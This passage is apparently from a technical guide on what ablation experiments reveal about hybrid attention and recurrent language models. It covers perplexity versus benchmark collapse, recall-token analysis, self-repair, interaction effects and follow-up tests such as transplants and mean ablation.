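Average perplexity can understate how much a model depends on attention. When Borobia and colleagues removed attention from Falcon-H1-0.5B, its perplexity on WikiText-2 rose to 3.2 times the baseline, which is still far better than guessing. But its score on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 40% to zero, and its score on MMLU fell from 56.8% to 22.8%, slightly below the 25% that guessing would give.

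### Benchmark scores without each pathway

The other results show the same mismatch. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions, and guessing gives about 25% on it and on HellaSwag:

| Model | Removed | Perplexity ratio | MMLU | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Nothing | 1 | 48.9% | 35% | 74.2% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Attention | 82 | 21.4% | 0% | 22.7% | 34.1% |
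| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Linear attention | 35,200 | 25.0% | 0% | 26.1% | 26.8% |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Nothing | 1 | 56.8% | 40% | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Attention | 3.2 | 22.8% | 0% | 21.4% | 36.9% |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | SSM | 53 | 22.4% | 3% | 21.1% | 26.5% |

A fifth benchmark, TruthfulQA, adds little because the intact models scored only 28.5% and 22.3% on it. The GSM8K scores come from 100 problems, so the difference between 0% and 3% is three problems.

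Every removal left the model scoring at about chance level on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, although the perplexity ratios range from 3.2 to 35,200. Scores that low can't show which removal did more damage. Perplexity can, but it doesn't show that Falcon has lost the ability to answer these questions.

HellaSwag is the exception, since its scores follow perplexity. Falcon kept 45% of its margin over guessing without attention, but only 6% without the recurrent pathway. Qwen kept 34% and 7%, respectively. This makes sense because choosing the best ending to a passage is similar to predicting ordinary text.

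The random controls seem to show that removing attention layers does no more harm than removing the same number of random layers. Qwen averaged 21.0% over the five benchmarks without its six attention layers and 20.6% without six random layers. Without its 18 linear-attention layers it averaged 20.2%, compared with 19.9% without 18 random layers. For Falcon, Borobia and colleagues give a control only for removing the SSM branches.

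However, a model that solved no mathematics problems and guessed on the other four tests, with a 25% chance of success on each question, would average 20%. The controls therefore compare models whose scores have all fallen to the level of guessing. Removing other layers can lower accuracy just as much, but this comparison can't show whether attention matters more than other layers for these tasks. Removing only one or two layers at a time would leave scores high enough to compare.

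### Why the average hides recall

Perplexity gives every token equal weight, and few tokens in ordinary text require exact recall of something earlier. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) measured how much those tokens matter by training 17 models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. Some models used attention, and others used gated convolutions, which combine tokens with filters that do not adapt to the text.

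Under one rule for finding recall tokens automatically, a token counts if it completes a pair of adjacent tokens that appeared earlier in the same text and at most 1,250 times in the training data. Suppose an article mentions "Tim Rice" and later repeats the name. The second "Rice" is a recall token, because a model can predict it after "Tim" by looking back. The frequency limit excludes pairs such as "of the", which a model can learn in training.

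Recall tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average difference in loss between the attention models and the gated-convolution models. The calculation is:

share due to recall = (fraction of recall tokens × gap on recall tokens) / gap on all tokens

Two of the smaller models show how this works. Hyena is one of the gated-convolution designs:

| Model | Loss on all tokens | Loss on recall tokens | Loss on other tokens |
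|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, 125 million parameters | 2.40 | 0.77 | 2.52 |
| Hyena, 158 million parameters | 2.45 | 1.61 | 2.51 |
| Gap (nats) | 0.05 | 0.84 | −0.01 |

Hyena's overall perplexity was only 5% higher than the attention model's, but its perplexity on recall tokens was more than twice as high. Recall tokens made up 6.4% of all tokens, and Hyena's loss on them was 0.84 nats higher. Multiplying 0.84 by 0.064 gives 0.054 nats, which is the whole gap in average loss.

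Arora and colleagues compared separately trained models, so the 82% figure may not apply to a hybrid with its attention removed. The share also depends on how much worse the weaker model is at predicting other tokens. Recall tokens accounted for only 40% of the gap for a convolution design without gates, which was worse at predicting every kind of token.

Falcon without attention probably resembles that weaker design. Its average loss rose by 1.15 nats. If the whole rise came from 6.4% of the tokens, the loss on those tokens would have risen by an average of 18 nats, but guessing evenly among 250,000 tokens gives a loss of only 12.4 nats. So removing attention almost certainly harmed many ordinary predictions too.

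Perplexity would rise much less if a model lost only its recall. If its loss rose by 4 nats on 6.4% of the tokens and stayed the same on the rest, the average loss would rise by 0.26 nats and perplexity by only 29%. Averaging has the same effect in the four-token example in the section on calculating perplexity, but the affected tokens are rarer here.

### A ranking that depends on the text

Lee and colleagues tested whether the choice of text changes which pathway looks more important. They removed either the attention or the recurrent layers from Qwen3.5 and measured the rise in loss on PG19, a collection of books, and on a set of questions whose answers the model had to find in a supplied passage. They took the setup from *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling*, which scores models on the same family of recall tests.

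| Removed | Rise in loss on books | Rise in loss on retrieval questions |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Recurrent layers | 3.7 | 1.5 |

Removing the recurrent layers raised the loss on books 2.8 times as much as removing attention did, but on the questions, removing attention raised the loss 3.5 times as much as removing the recurrent layers did. If the losses are in nats, removing attention multiplied perplexity by about 3.7 on books and by about 200 on the questions.

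The claim that a hybrid model relies mainly on its recurrent pathway therefore holds, at best, for ordinary prose. A researcher who tested the same model only on retrieval questions would have concluded the opposite.

The rise of 1.3 on books is much closer to Falcon's 1.15 than to the 4.41 for Qwen3.5-0.8B, which lost feed-forward parts along with its attention. This suggests that removing the feed-forward parts caused much of Qwen's rise. This is only weak evidence, because the texts differ, the models probably differ in size, and the two groups may have removed attention differently.

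In a test of this kind, the experimenter should score only the answer tokens. If a three-token answer follows a 1,000-token passage, a rise of 5.3 nats on each answer token adds only 0.016 nats to the average over the whole prompt.

### Retrieval without attention

Michalak and Abreu used a stricter test. They took a collection of essays, hid in it a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, then asked each model for the best thing to do in San Francisco. They gave each model 100 prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, with the sentence at one of ten depths. When they zeroed every attention head, Jamba and both RecurrentGemma models scored zero.

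In the main runs, Michalak and Abreu left attention on while the model read the prompt and switched it off only when the model began to write its answer. The recurrent layers had processed the essays with attention's help, but the model still couldn't produce the sentence from what those layers had stored. Giving the model the context and question twice, a technique from *Just read twice* (2024) meant to help recurrent models with recall, made no difference.

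Jamba kept near-perfect retrieval with only about 15% of its attention heads, the ones that concentrated their attention on the fewest tokens. It lost about six points on MMLU with those heads alone and about 42 with no attention heads.

GLUE would not have revealed any of this, because Jamba's score fell less with no attention heads (6.6 points) than with 15% of them (9.1 points). A benchmark on which a model does slightly better with less attention can't show what attention contributes, so adding an arbitrary benchmark to a perplexity test does not solve the problem.

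Michalak and Abreu's conclusion that retrieval depends exclusively on attention fits the three models they tested, but not recurrent layers in general. Yang and colleagues found that Gated DeltaNet trained without attention can reliably retrieve a number from a short text. The recurrent layers of a hybrid may never learn to retrieve because attention already does it well.

### What crosses from a document to a question

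Removing a whole pathway also disrupts how the model processes nearby words, so it may answer wrongly because it failed to process the question, not because it lost information from the document. To avoid this problem, the masks and cache methods described earlier can block one pathway only at the boundary between document and question.

Lee and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-4B on 8,200 questions from six datasets, with contexts averaging 84,000 tokens. Accuracy was 30.2% when both attention and the recurrent state could carry information from the context to the question. It fell to 20.2% with only attention and to 5.1% with only the recurrent state. Blocking both would show how many of the questions in that 5.1% the model could answer without the context.

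The kind of question also affected how much accuracy the model kept with attention alone. It kept 63% of its accuracy when the answer appeared word for word in the document and 46% when it did not. It kept 60% on questions that needed one piece of evidence and 50% on those that needed several. The recurrent state seems to help most when the model has to combine or rephrase information.

These results appear to conflict with the results on books, where removing the recurrent layers did more harm. The likely explanation is that recurrent layers do much of their processing within a short stretch of text, and this continues when the state is blocked at one boundary but not when the layers are removed. The experiments also used different tasks, so they do not resolve the apparent conflict.

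Afendulev and colleagues chose much smaller tasks, each meant to test a single ability, and compared keeping both memories with keeping only attention's cache or only the recurrent state. Their results, as percentages, were:

| Task | Qwen3.5-4B: both | Cache only | State only | Falcon-H1-3B: both | Cache only | State only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a dictionary | 100 | 89 | 0 | 100 | 64 | 0 |
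| Give the item at a position in a list | 100 | 98 | 0 | 96 | 83 | 0 |
| Answer in the requested language | 97 | 1 | 70 | 94 | 1 | 79 |
| Stay in character | 69 | 14 | 49 | 71 | 6 | 28 |

The dictionaries had only 15 to 30 entries and the lists only 4 to 10 items, so the zeros probably don't come from a lack of space in the recurrent state.

The researchers then wrote pairs of contexts, each with its own dictionary and instruction about the language of the answer, and combined the cache from one with the recurrent state from the other. In Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Falcon-H1-3B, at least 98% of the answers gave the value from the cache's context in the language requested in the state's context.

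The division is weaker in the larger Falcon models. Falcon-H1-7B followed this pattern in 87% to 89% of its answers, and Falcon-H1-34B in about 71%. The 34B model even stayed in character more often with the cache alone (33%) than with the state alone (18%). Size alone doesn't explain this, because Qwen3.5-27B followed the pattern about 95% of the time.

With only attention's cache, Qwen3.5-9B could name the language it was instructed to use in 90% of trials, but it answered in that language in only 5%.

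The recurrent state also seems to keep the gist of a text without the exact words. Afendulev and colleagues gave the models lists such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and asked whether the word "sleep" had been in the list. With only the recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly answered yes for 87% of such lists, compared with 10% when the word was unrelated to the list. With only the cache, it never made either mistake. Knowing the topic is often enough to predict the next word of an article, which may be why perplexity on ordinary text can stay fairly low when exact recall is gone.

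Perplexity on Wikipedia would also not measure much of what the recurrent state does here. Encyclopedia articles rarely contain instructions such as "answer in French", so a model could lose the ability to follow them without any effect on its score.

### Abilities that training can restore

A score of zero shows what a trained model can do with a pathway missing. Further training can change it.

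In experiments by Lee and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning made Qwen3.5-4B rely even more on attention. Accuracy on the questions rose from 30.2% to 34.6% with both pathways and from 20.2% to 25.0% with attention alone, but stayed at about 5% with the recurrent state alone. In a text-based game, fine-tuning raised the success rate from 27.0% to 78.5% with both pathways, from 6.0% to 52.0% with attention alone, and only from 2.5% to 4.0% with the recurrent state alone. A measurement on a base model may therefore not apply to its fine-tuned versions.

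Lee and colleagues then added a second training objective, in which the model had to answer while a mask hid the document from attention. Accuracy rose to 22.8% with the recurrent state alone and to 38.5% with both pathways. The recurrent state could evidently carry much more information than the original model had learned to store in it.

Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, trained models to imitate Llama-3.2-1B, a Transformer with 512 attention heads. The models kept only a few of those heads, or none, and used recurrent components in place of the rest.

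| Benchmark | Llama-3.2-1B | No attention heads | Ten attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.0% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| GSM8K | 33.1% | 25.1% | 34.4% |
| SWDE (finding facts in web pages) | 78.6% | 27.7% | 71.1% |
| Looking up a value by its key | 99.3% | 13.2% | 99.0% |

On six tests of knowledge and common sense, the model trained without attention did as well as the original on average. It also solved a quarter of the GSM8K problems, while Falcon solved none with its attention switched off. Falcon's collapse in mathematics is therefore poor evidence that mathematics needs attention, since much of it probably comes from the sudden removal. However, the model trained without attention was still poor at looking things up.

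The ARC-Challenge results suggest that test format also matters. Llama-3.2-1B scored 38.1% and the version without attention scored 38.0%, whereas both hybrids in the study by Borobia and colleagues started above 73% and fell to chance. The large difference between intact models of similar size suggests that the two groups presented the questions differently. If a prompt labels the possible answers with letters, the model has to retrieve the letter that matches its choice from earlier in the prompt. A test that scores the text of each possible answer avoids this step.

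### Perplexity as a guide to long contexts

Researchers often use perplexity on long documents to judge how well a model handles them. *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* checked this on models with different arrangements of attention and Mamba layers, comparing perplexity on 16,000-token sequences with accuracy on other tests. The correlation was 0.814 for commonsense reasoning but only 0.542 for recall.

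Squaring these correlations shows that performance on long text accounted for 66% of the variation in commonsense scores and 29% of the variation in recall. If the calculation included all 17 models the study trained, the 95% interval for the weaker correlation runs from about 0.08 to 0.81, so the true relationship could be anywhere from almost absent to quite strong. The recall tests averaged only 1,000 to 2,500 tokens, so they don't show how well perplexity would predict recall over much longer distances.

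Changes in perplexity within one design are more informative than its overall level. Bick and colleagues added attention heads to their models in order of importance for retrieval. The first ten to twenty heads lowered perplexity the most and produced most of the improvement in retrieval. But Bick and colleagues warn against reading too much into the overall level, because some recurrent models have lower perplexity than Transformers but are worse at predicting recall tokens.

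Long documents do not guarantee a demanding test either. Most words in a novel can probably be predicted from the few pages before them, so even a window of 64,000 tokens may contain few predictions that depend on more distant text. This could explain why Saikumar and Varghese found that removing attention layers did only slightly more harm in long contexts than in short ones.

### Reporting a profile

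A better test splits the rise in loss by token type and position, and adds texts that require retrieval. The procedure for measuring perplexity already stores the loss on every token, so the splits need no further runs.

*Just read twice* describes a workable way to mark recall tokens. It counts pairs of adjacent tokens in 10 million training documents, then marks tokens in 3,200 test sequences of 2,048 tokens each. It scores only the second half of each sequence, so every scored token has at least 1,024 tokens before it. One comparison includes only recall tokens whose earlier occurrence is at least 1,024 tokens back. Most developers do not publish their training data, but counts from a large public collection should be good enough to exclude common pairs.

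The average rise then divides exactly into two contributions:

average rise = (fraction of recall tokens × their rise) + (fraction of other tokens × their rise)

The intact model usually predicts recall tokens well, so their loss has more room to rise than the loss on other tokens. In the 125-million-parameter attention model from *Zoology*, the average loss was 0.77 on recall tokens and 2.52 on the others. A fair comparison therefore uses other tokens that the intact model predicted equally well. If the ablation raises the loss much more on recall tokens than on these, it has damaged recall in particular.

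As Arora and colleagues point out, models often have to recall something from a phrase that is similar but not identical to the earlier one, and the rule misses these cases. It also marks some tokens that a model could predict from grammar or general knowledge. The recall figure is therefore an estimate, and the retrieval questions provide a separate check on it.

For retrieval questions, the experimenter needs one more measurement: the loss on the answers when the intact model sees the question without the document. This gives a natural scale:

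share of the document's benefit lost = (L_ablated − L_intact) / (L_no document − L_intact)

Suppose the loss on the answer tokens is 0.5 with the document, 4.5 without it, and 3.5 with the document but no attention. The document lowers the loss by 4 and removing attention raises it by 3, so the ablation removes three quarters of the document's benefit. If this share is above 1, the altered model does worse than the intact model does without the document, so the ablation has damaged more than retrieval.

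Asking the same questions after increasingly long documents shows how the damage from removing attention changes with distance. Borobia and colleagues acknowledge that their short prompts limit what they can conclude about long contexts. Repeating the questions at context lengths of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens would address that problem with little extra work.

A full profile has these entries:

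| Entry | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Rise in loss on all tokens, with the perplexity ratio |
| Recall tokens | Rise on recall tokens, on equally easy tokens and on all others |
| Distance | Rise on recall tokens, grouped by how far back the earlier occurrence is |
| Position | Rise in long documents, grouped by how many tokens come before |
| Retrieval questions | Rise on the answer tokens and the share of the document's benefit lost, at several lengths |
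| Tasks | Accuracy on tests where the altered model still scores above guessing |

The experimenter should fill in the same entries for the recurrent pathway and the random controls. In Qwen3.5, the rise of 5.3 on retrieval questions from removing attention is much more informative when compared with the rise of 1.5 from removing the recurrent layers.

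## Judging what ablation says about internal structure

A profile of losses shows what a model can no longer do without one of its pathways. Ablation alone doesn't justify the further inference researchers usually want to make, from "retrieval fails without attention" to "attention does the retrieving", though that inference is often right. A model can fail badly after losing a part that contributes very little to the computation, and it can still get every answer right after losing a part that normally determines the answer.

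### Large damage from a part with a small role

Zeng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. The intact model answered correctly every time. When they zeroed the token mixers in its first three layers, all of which are recurrent, it got almost every answer wrong.

The token-by-token linear map that undid most of the damage to perplexity also brought accuracy back to 1.00, so the lookup does not depend on anything these layers gather from other tokens, including those in the dictionary.

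Another experiment shows what the three layers, which Zeng and colleagues call the Encode block, contribute to the lookup. The researchers changed an entry from "apple=red" to "apple=yellow", but replaced the layers' output for "yellow" with their output for "red" from the original prompt. The model answered "red" in 98% of cases. When the researchers replaced only the embedding, the vector that enters the first layer, the model answered "red" every time. The word's identity was therefore available before the first layer ran, and for this task the three layers only have to pass it on in a form that later layers can use.

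A part can also be indispensable because it supplies a constant. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small four-layer Transformer into thousands of simple pieces and removed them in different combinations. After an opening angle bracket, "u", a comma and "v", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Three pieces of the last layer's attention output contribute to this prediction. Removing two of them only lowered the probability to 0.498, but removing the third made the prediction collapse. They call this third piece a "bias" and think it probably matters because it sets the typical size of the model's internal values, not because it computes anything about brackets.

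Zeroing all the attention in that layer would have made it look essential for closing brackets. The attention in the previous layer has a more specific role. Removing its pieces cut the probability of the closing angle bracket to 0.02 and raised that of the round closing bracket from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still predicted a closing bracket, but no longer the right kind. In a perplexity test, too, an experimenter can learn something about a part's role by checking which tokens gain probability when the correct one loses it.

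A part that matters for every task deserves particular suspicion. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits (the sets of parts that account for a behaviour) across six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B. Three attention heads are in all six circuits, and one of them acts as an attention sink.

### Small damage from a part with a large role

In Qwen3.5-9B, the dictionary lookup first succeeds at an attention layer halfway through the model. Zeng and colleagues call this layer the reader and the three recurrent layers just before it the Address block. Zeroing the block's token mixers left accuracy at 1.00, so by that measure the block does nothing.

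They then took two prompts with the same dictionary, one with the query "banana" and the other with "ginger", and copied the Address block's output at the final token from the first prompt into the second. In 99% of pairs, the model answered the second prompt with the value for "banana" instead of the value for "ginger". Copying the output of any other recurrent block had no effect.

Both results can be true because later attention layers find the answer when the reader fails. Removing the Address block cut the reader's attention to the correct entry from 0.83 to 0.06, and cut the correct value's lead over an alternative from 23.8 to 11.6 in raw score. But a lead of 11.6 still makes the correct value about 100,000 times as likely as the alternative, so accuracy and perplexity would hardly change. On a harder version of the prompt, which put each value before its key, accuracy without the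 block fell to 0.76.

The same experiment on other Qwen3.5 models gave very different results for removal but not for transplants. The two largest models have several Address blocks, which the researchers removed or transplanted together:

| Model | Accuracy without the Address blocks | Answers redirected by a transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.94 | 0.70 |
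| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The Address blocks have much the same role in all six models, but the damage from removing them ranges from almost total to none. Zeng and colleagues explain that in the 4B and 9B models, later recurrent layers carry a weaker version of the same signal, which has little influence until the stronger one is missing. The 35B model, a mixture of experts, lost most of its accuracy, so larger models do not always withstand the removal better.

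### Self-repair

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured it by comparing a layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output changes the final scores when everything else stays fixed. The total effect, which ablation measures, also includes how later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, whereas it should be larger if removing a layer also disrupts the layers after it.

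McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Transformer on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts. When they replaced the output of a middle layer, later parts of the model made up for about 70% of the lost score. The model had no dropout during training, so this self-repair does not depend on dropout.

Some of the compensation came from a later attention layer whose contribution grew. The rest came from late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading token's score but lowered it less once attention stopped raising it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple example of the second mechanism. An early part adds x to a token's score, which causes a later part to subtract 0.7x. Removing the early part also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x.

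If a backup takes over, the model has two ways to do the job. If ablation instead releases a brake, the model may have only one, and the early part's net contribution was always 0.3x. Ablation measures that net contribution correctly but doesn't reveal the larger opposing effects that produce it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like repair is usually a brake coming off. They studied four models that judge statements as true or false. Instead of deleting the main signal, they weakened it in steps and measured how other units responded. A backup that switches on when the main signal fails should contribute a constant amount at first and then change abruptly. Most units followed a straight line instead:

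contribution = own part + γ × dose

The dose is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is removed and −1 when the opposite signal replaces it. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those worked against the main signal. Lines fitted to the responses at three doses predicted the responses at two other doses with a median error within 9% of the response range. This is good evidence against sudden switching in these units, but the researchers chose units that write words about truth and falsity and tested only one narrow kind of task.

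*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls the same phenomenon "dormant backups". Its main example is a prompt for GPT-2 small, "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where three attention heads help the model predict "Mary". The model's raw score for "Mary" is 2.57 higher than for "John". Removing all three heads changes this gap by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate.

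Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part when each part is measured in the intact model. They therefore measure the effect of removing each candidate with and without the main heads present, and rank candidates by how much larger the effect is when the main heads are absent. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

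"Dormant" may be the wrong word for some of these heads. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads from the same circuit, and the seven that followed their straight line all opposed the main signal. Other evidence suggests that both mechanisms occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as ten retrieval heads were removed from Pythia-410M one at a time, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress repeated words almost stopped doing so.

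Because of self-repair, removing one head or layer at a time is an unreliable way to rank attention layers. Removing all attention at once leaves no attention head to take over, but the feed-forward layers can still compensate, as can the recurrent layers in a hybrid model.

### Both pathways take part in retrieval

Zeroing all of a hybrid model's attention makes it fail at retrieval. Zeng and colleagues found that zeroing only the token mixer of the first recurrent layer does too. The two parts can't each do all of the retrieval, so failure after removing one part doesn't show that this part alone does it.

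Zeng and colleagues tested whether the Address block affects the reader's query or the keys of the dictionary entries. When they removed the block from the computation of the query alone, the reader selected the correct entry on only about half of the prompts. When they removed it from the computation of the keys alone, the reader selected the correct entry every time. In this model, the recurrent layers build the query, and attention uses it to look up the value.

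The Address block from Qwen3.5-0.8B also works in another model. Granite4.0-1B, an IBM hybrid that uses Mamba-2, retrieved the right value only 1% of the time without its own Address block. With the Qwen block substituted and connected by fitted linear maps, it succeeded 92% of the time. When the borrowed block's token mixers were zeroed, the success rate was 28%, so most of the recovery came from the recurrent computation.

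Suppose a story states that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, and a model is asked where the ball is. It has to find "Alice" first and then use it as a key to find "garden". Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, copied the final token's residual vector from one such story into another where Alice is somewhere else. Vectors taken before a certain attention layer raised the probability of Alice's location in the second story, which means they carried the key, while vectors taken after that layer favoured the answer from the first story.

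An attention layer converted the key into an answer in all twelve models tested. In Nemotron-H, a hybrid from Nvidia, attention accounted for 95% of this conversion, although only four of the model's 28 token mixers are attention layers. The recurrent layers carried the key to the attention layer that used it.

Some recurrent layers can also retrieve. Kale and colleagues replaced the memory of the story stored in the layers after a hybrid's last attention layer. They took the new memory from two stories that differed only in that Alice and Bob had swapped places. In four of seven hybrids, the swap multiplied the odds of the newly stored place, relative to the place in the original story, by 1.3 to 2.7. The effect was largest in Nemotron-H, where it appeared in all 200 stories. Swapping two places irrelevant to the question changed the odds by a factor of only 1.06. The answer from the last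 attention layer already had a large lead, so the swap usually changed the odds without changing the answer.

Zeroing attention could not have revealed this. In all five sequential hybrids that Kale and colleagues studied, the key became much easier to detect after an attention layer, so without attention it might never form. The later recurrent layers would then have no key to look up, and the model would fail even if their memory held the right fact. Michalak and Abreu's conclusion that retrieval depends exclusively on attention is therefore too strong for some hybrids.

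However, three of the seven hybrids showed no such retrieval, and Nemotron-H showed none when the stories used numbers instead of places. Afendulev and colleagues found that the recurrent state can fail to preserve which items belong together. After a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight", models with only the recurrent state often misidentified "sunlight" as a list item. Their study tested different hybrids and counted whole answers, so the two results may be compatible. A weak link between a person and a place could change the probabilities without being strong enough to produce a correct answer.

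### Why separate effects do not add up

The damage from removing each pathway separately need not add up to the damage from removing both. For example, suppose the earlier text determines which of two otherwise equally likely words comes next, as with "York" and "Jersey". Losing this information raises the loss from about zero to 0.69 nats.

In one version, the recurrent pathway builds the query and attention does the lookup, so the model needs both. This is like a product, which is zero if either factor is zero. In the other version, each pathway can supply the word by itself, so the model needs only one or the other:

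| Rise in loss (nats) | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Remove attention | 0.69 | 0 |
| Remove recurrence | 0.69 | 0 |
| Sum of the separate rises | 1.39 | 0 |
| Remove both | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When both are needed, the separate rises count the same loss twice. When either is enough, they miss it altogether. The difference is the interaction:

interaction = rise(both) − rise(attention) − rise(recurrence)

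It is −0.69 in the first version and +0.69 in the second. Measuring it in a hybrid takes only one extra run, with both pathways removed. If the two rises in loss for Falcon-H1-0.5B added, that run would raise its perplexity from 5.6 to about 930. A much lower figure would suggest that each pathway depends on the other, while a much higher one would suggest that each can compensate for the other's removal, or that the model breaks down when too much is removed at once.

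Even the sign of an interaction can depend on the unit of measurement. Bushnaq and colleagues removed two feed-forward pieces that help predict the closing angle bracket. The bracket's probability fell from 0.547 to 0.158 without one, to 0.243 without the other and to 0.046 without both. The separate falls in probability add up to 0.69, more than the joint fall of 0.50, so the pieces seem to overlap. But the separate rises in loss add up to 2.05 nats, less than the joint rise of 2.48, so on this scale the pieces seem to compensate for each other. Hu makes the related point that the results of different removals should not be treated as shares of a total, because perplexity is nonlinear and the parts were trained together.

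Shapley values are a standard way to divide a joint effect fairly. They come from game theory, where they share a reward among players according to what each contributes. For two pathways, the share of attention is the average of what its removal costs when recurrence is present and when it is absent:

share(attention) = ½ × [rise(attention) + rise(both) − rise(recurrence)]

With more parts, the average covers every order in which an experimenter could remove them. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) applies this to attention heads by averaging how much the model improves when each head is switched on. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which allow more than 10⁴³ combinations, so researchers estimate the averages from a sample. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) uses such estimates to find heads that contribute to the model's handling of particular grammar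 rules.

Shapley values always add up to the joint effect, and a part with a backup gets some credit even if removing it alone does no harm. But in the example, attention and recurrence each get 0.35 nats in both versions. Researchers usually want to know whether two pathways need each other or can replace each other, and they can't tell from these averages, so the interaction should be reported alongside them. Shapley values also come from ablation runs, so a poor choice of replacement for the removed part distorts them just as much.

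### The case for ablation

Despite these limits, ablation has the advantage of being causal, which many alternatives are not. One common alternative is a probe, a small classifier trained to read some piece of information from a model's internal values. A probe can detect information whether or not the model uses it, so establishing that it does requires an intervention such as ablation. Kale and colleagues found that, in all twelve of their models, a probe could still read the key after the attention layer had converted it, even though the key had by then lost some or all of its influence on the answer.

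Ablation also takes little compute, and researchers can use it without a theory of what a part does. To test by transplant whether a layer carries the name of a dictionary key, someone must first think of that possibility and write suitable prompts. A perplexity test covers every token in ordinary text and can reveal a dependence that nobody expected.

Ablation is good at finding parts that a model doesn't need. It showed that the converted Mistral model ignored its new linear attention. Self-repair makes ablation less reliable for this purpose, but McGrath and colleagues point out that compensation is usually incomplete, so ablation still gives some signal. Zeng and colleagues could detect the effect of removing even the Address block in Qwen3.5-9B once they measured the correct value's lead as well as accuracy.

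A claim that part of a model does nothing should hold under more than one kind of removal. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues took apart gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Keeping only six pieces raised this to 0.895, which makes the other pieces look useless or harmful. But when the researchers removed those other pieces only partly, in the most harmful combination they could find, the probability fell below 0.0005. Many of those pieces push the prediction in opposite directions, so removing them all at once hides their effects, which cancel out.

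### Which test to run next

When attention ablation raises perplexity, follow-up tests can narrow down the reason:

| Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Mean or resampled ablation | Does the model need the part's response to the text, or only its usual output? |
| Fitted map applied to each token separately | Does the part carry information between tokens? |
| Joint removal | Do other parts cover for it? |
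| Restoring one part of a removed group | How much of the lost ability can that part bring back? |
| Transplant between matched prompts | What information does the part carry? |

Mean ablation is a good first test because it needs only one more pass and would reveal a part like the "bias" in the bracket example. If the results under different replacements disagree, it helps to weaken the signal in steps, as Ahmad and colleagues did. They show that zeros and means remove different amounts of the signal on different prompts, while a resampled value can reverse it. A curve over several strengths is easier to interpret than one removal of unknown strength.

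An experimenter records an attention layer's inputs and outputs on separate text, finds the linear function that best predicts each token's output from its input, and replaces the layer with that function. Any remaining rise in loss is an upper limit on how much the layer's communication between tokens had lowered the loss, because a more flexible token-by-token function might reduce the rise further.

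Joint removal can follow the procedure that Gong and colleagues use for attention heads. In a hybrid model, the experimenter would remove each recurrent layer once with attention on and once with it off. If removing a layer raises perplexity much more when attention is off, that layer may be compensating for the missing attention. The comparison works only if the model without attention still predicts far better than guessing.

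Researchers can also restore a part and measure how much of the loss this recovers. In a hybrid called Nano, Kale and colleagues removed the key before the first of two attention layers that use it, then replaced the output of one recurrent layer between them. The replacement cut the key's remaining effect by 64%, and putting the layer's original output back recovered 57% of the loss. The recurrent layer evidently supplies much of what the second attention layer uses, but not all of it.

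Restoring removed heads can also show that a group of them shares a role. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports 54 sets of attention heads whose removal produces a chosen impairment. In the 50 sets with more than one head, removing any single head did not produce the impairment. With a set removed, models answered a median of 4 out of 15 questions correctly. Restoring all the heads in the set while the model read the prompt raised the median to 8, close to the intact models' 8.5. Restoring only the best single head raised it to 5.5.

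Transplanting values from another prompt gives the most specific result but takes the most preparation. The two prompts should have the same length and layout and differ only in the information being tested. Kale and colleagues also track an answer that none of their hypotheses predicts, and subtract its change from the changes in the other answers so that a general disturbance does not count as evidence. Because the transplanted values come from a real prompt, they disrupt the model's internal state in fewer of the unnatural ways that zeros can.

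The position of the transplant also matters, since copying the Address block's output at the dictionary entries instead of at the final token changed nothing. A failed transplant can mislead for the same reason as a harmless removal. Granite4.0-7B has two attention layers that read the answer, each with its own Address block. Transplanting only the first block redirected at most 6% of answers, while transplanting both redirected at least 90%.

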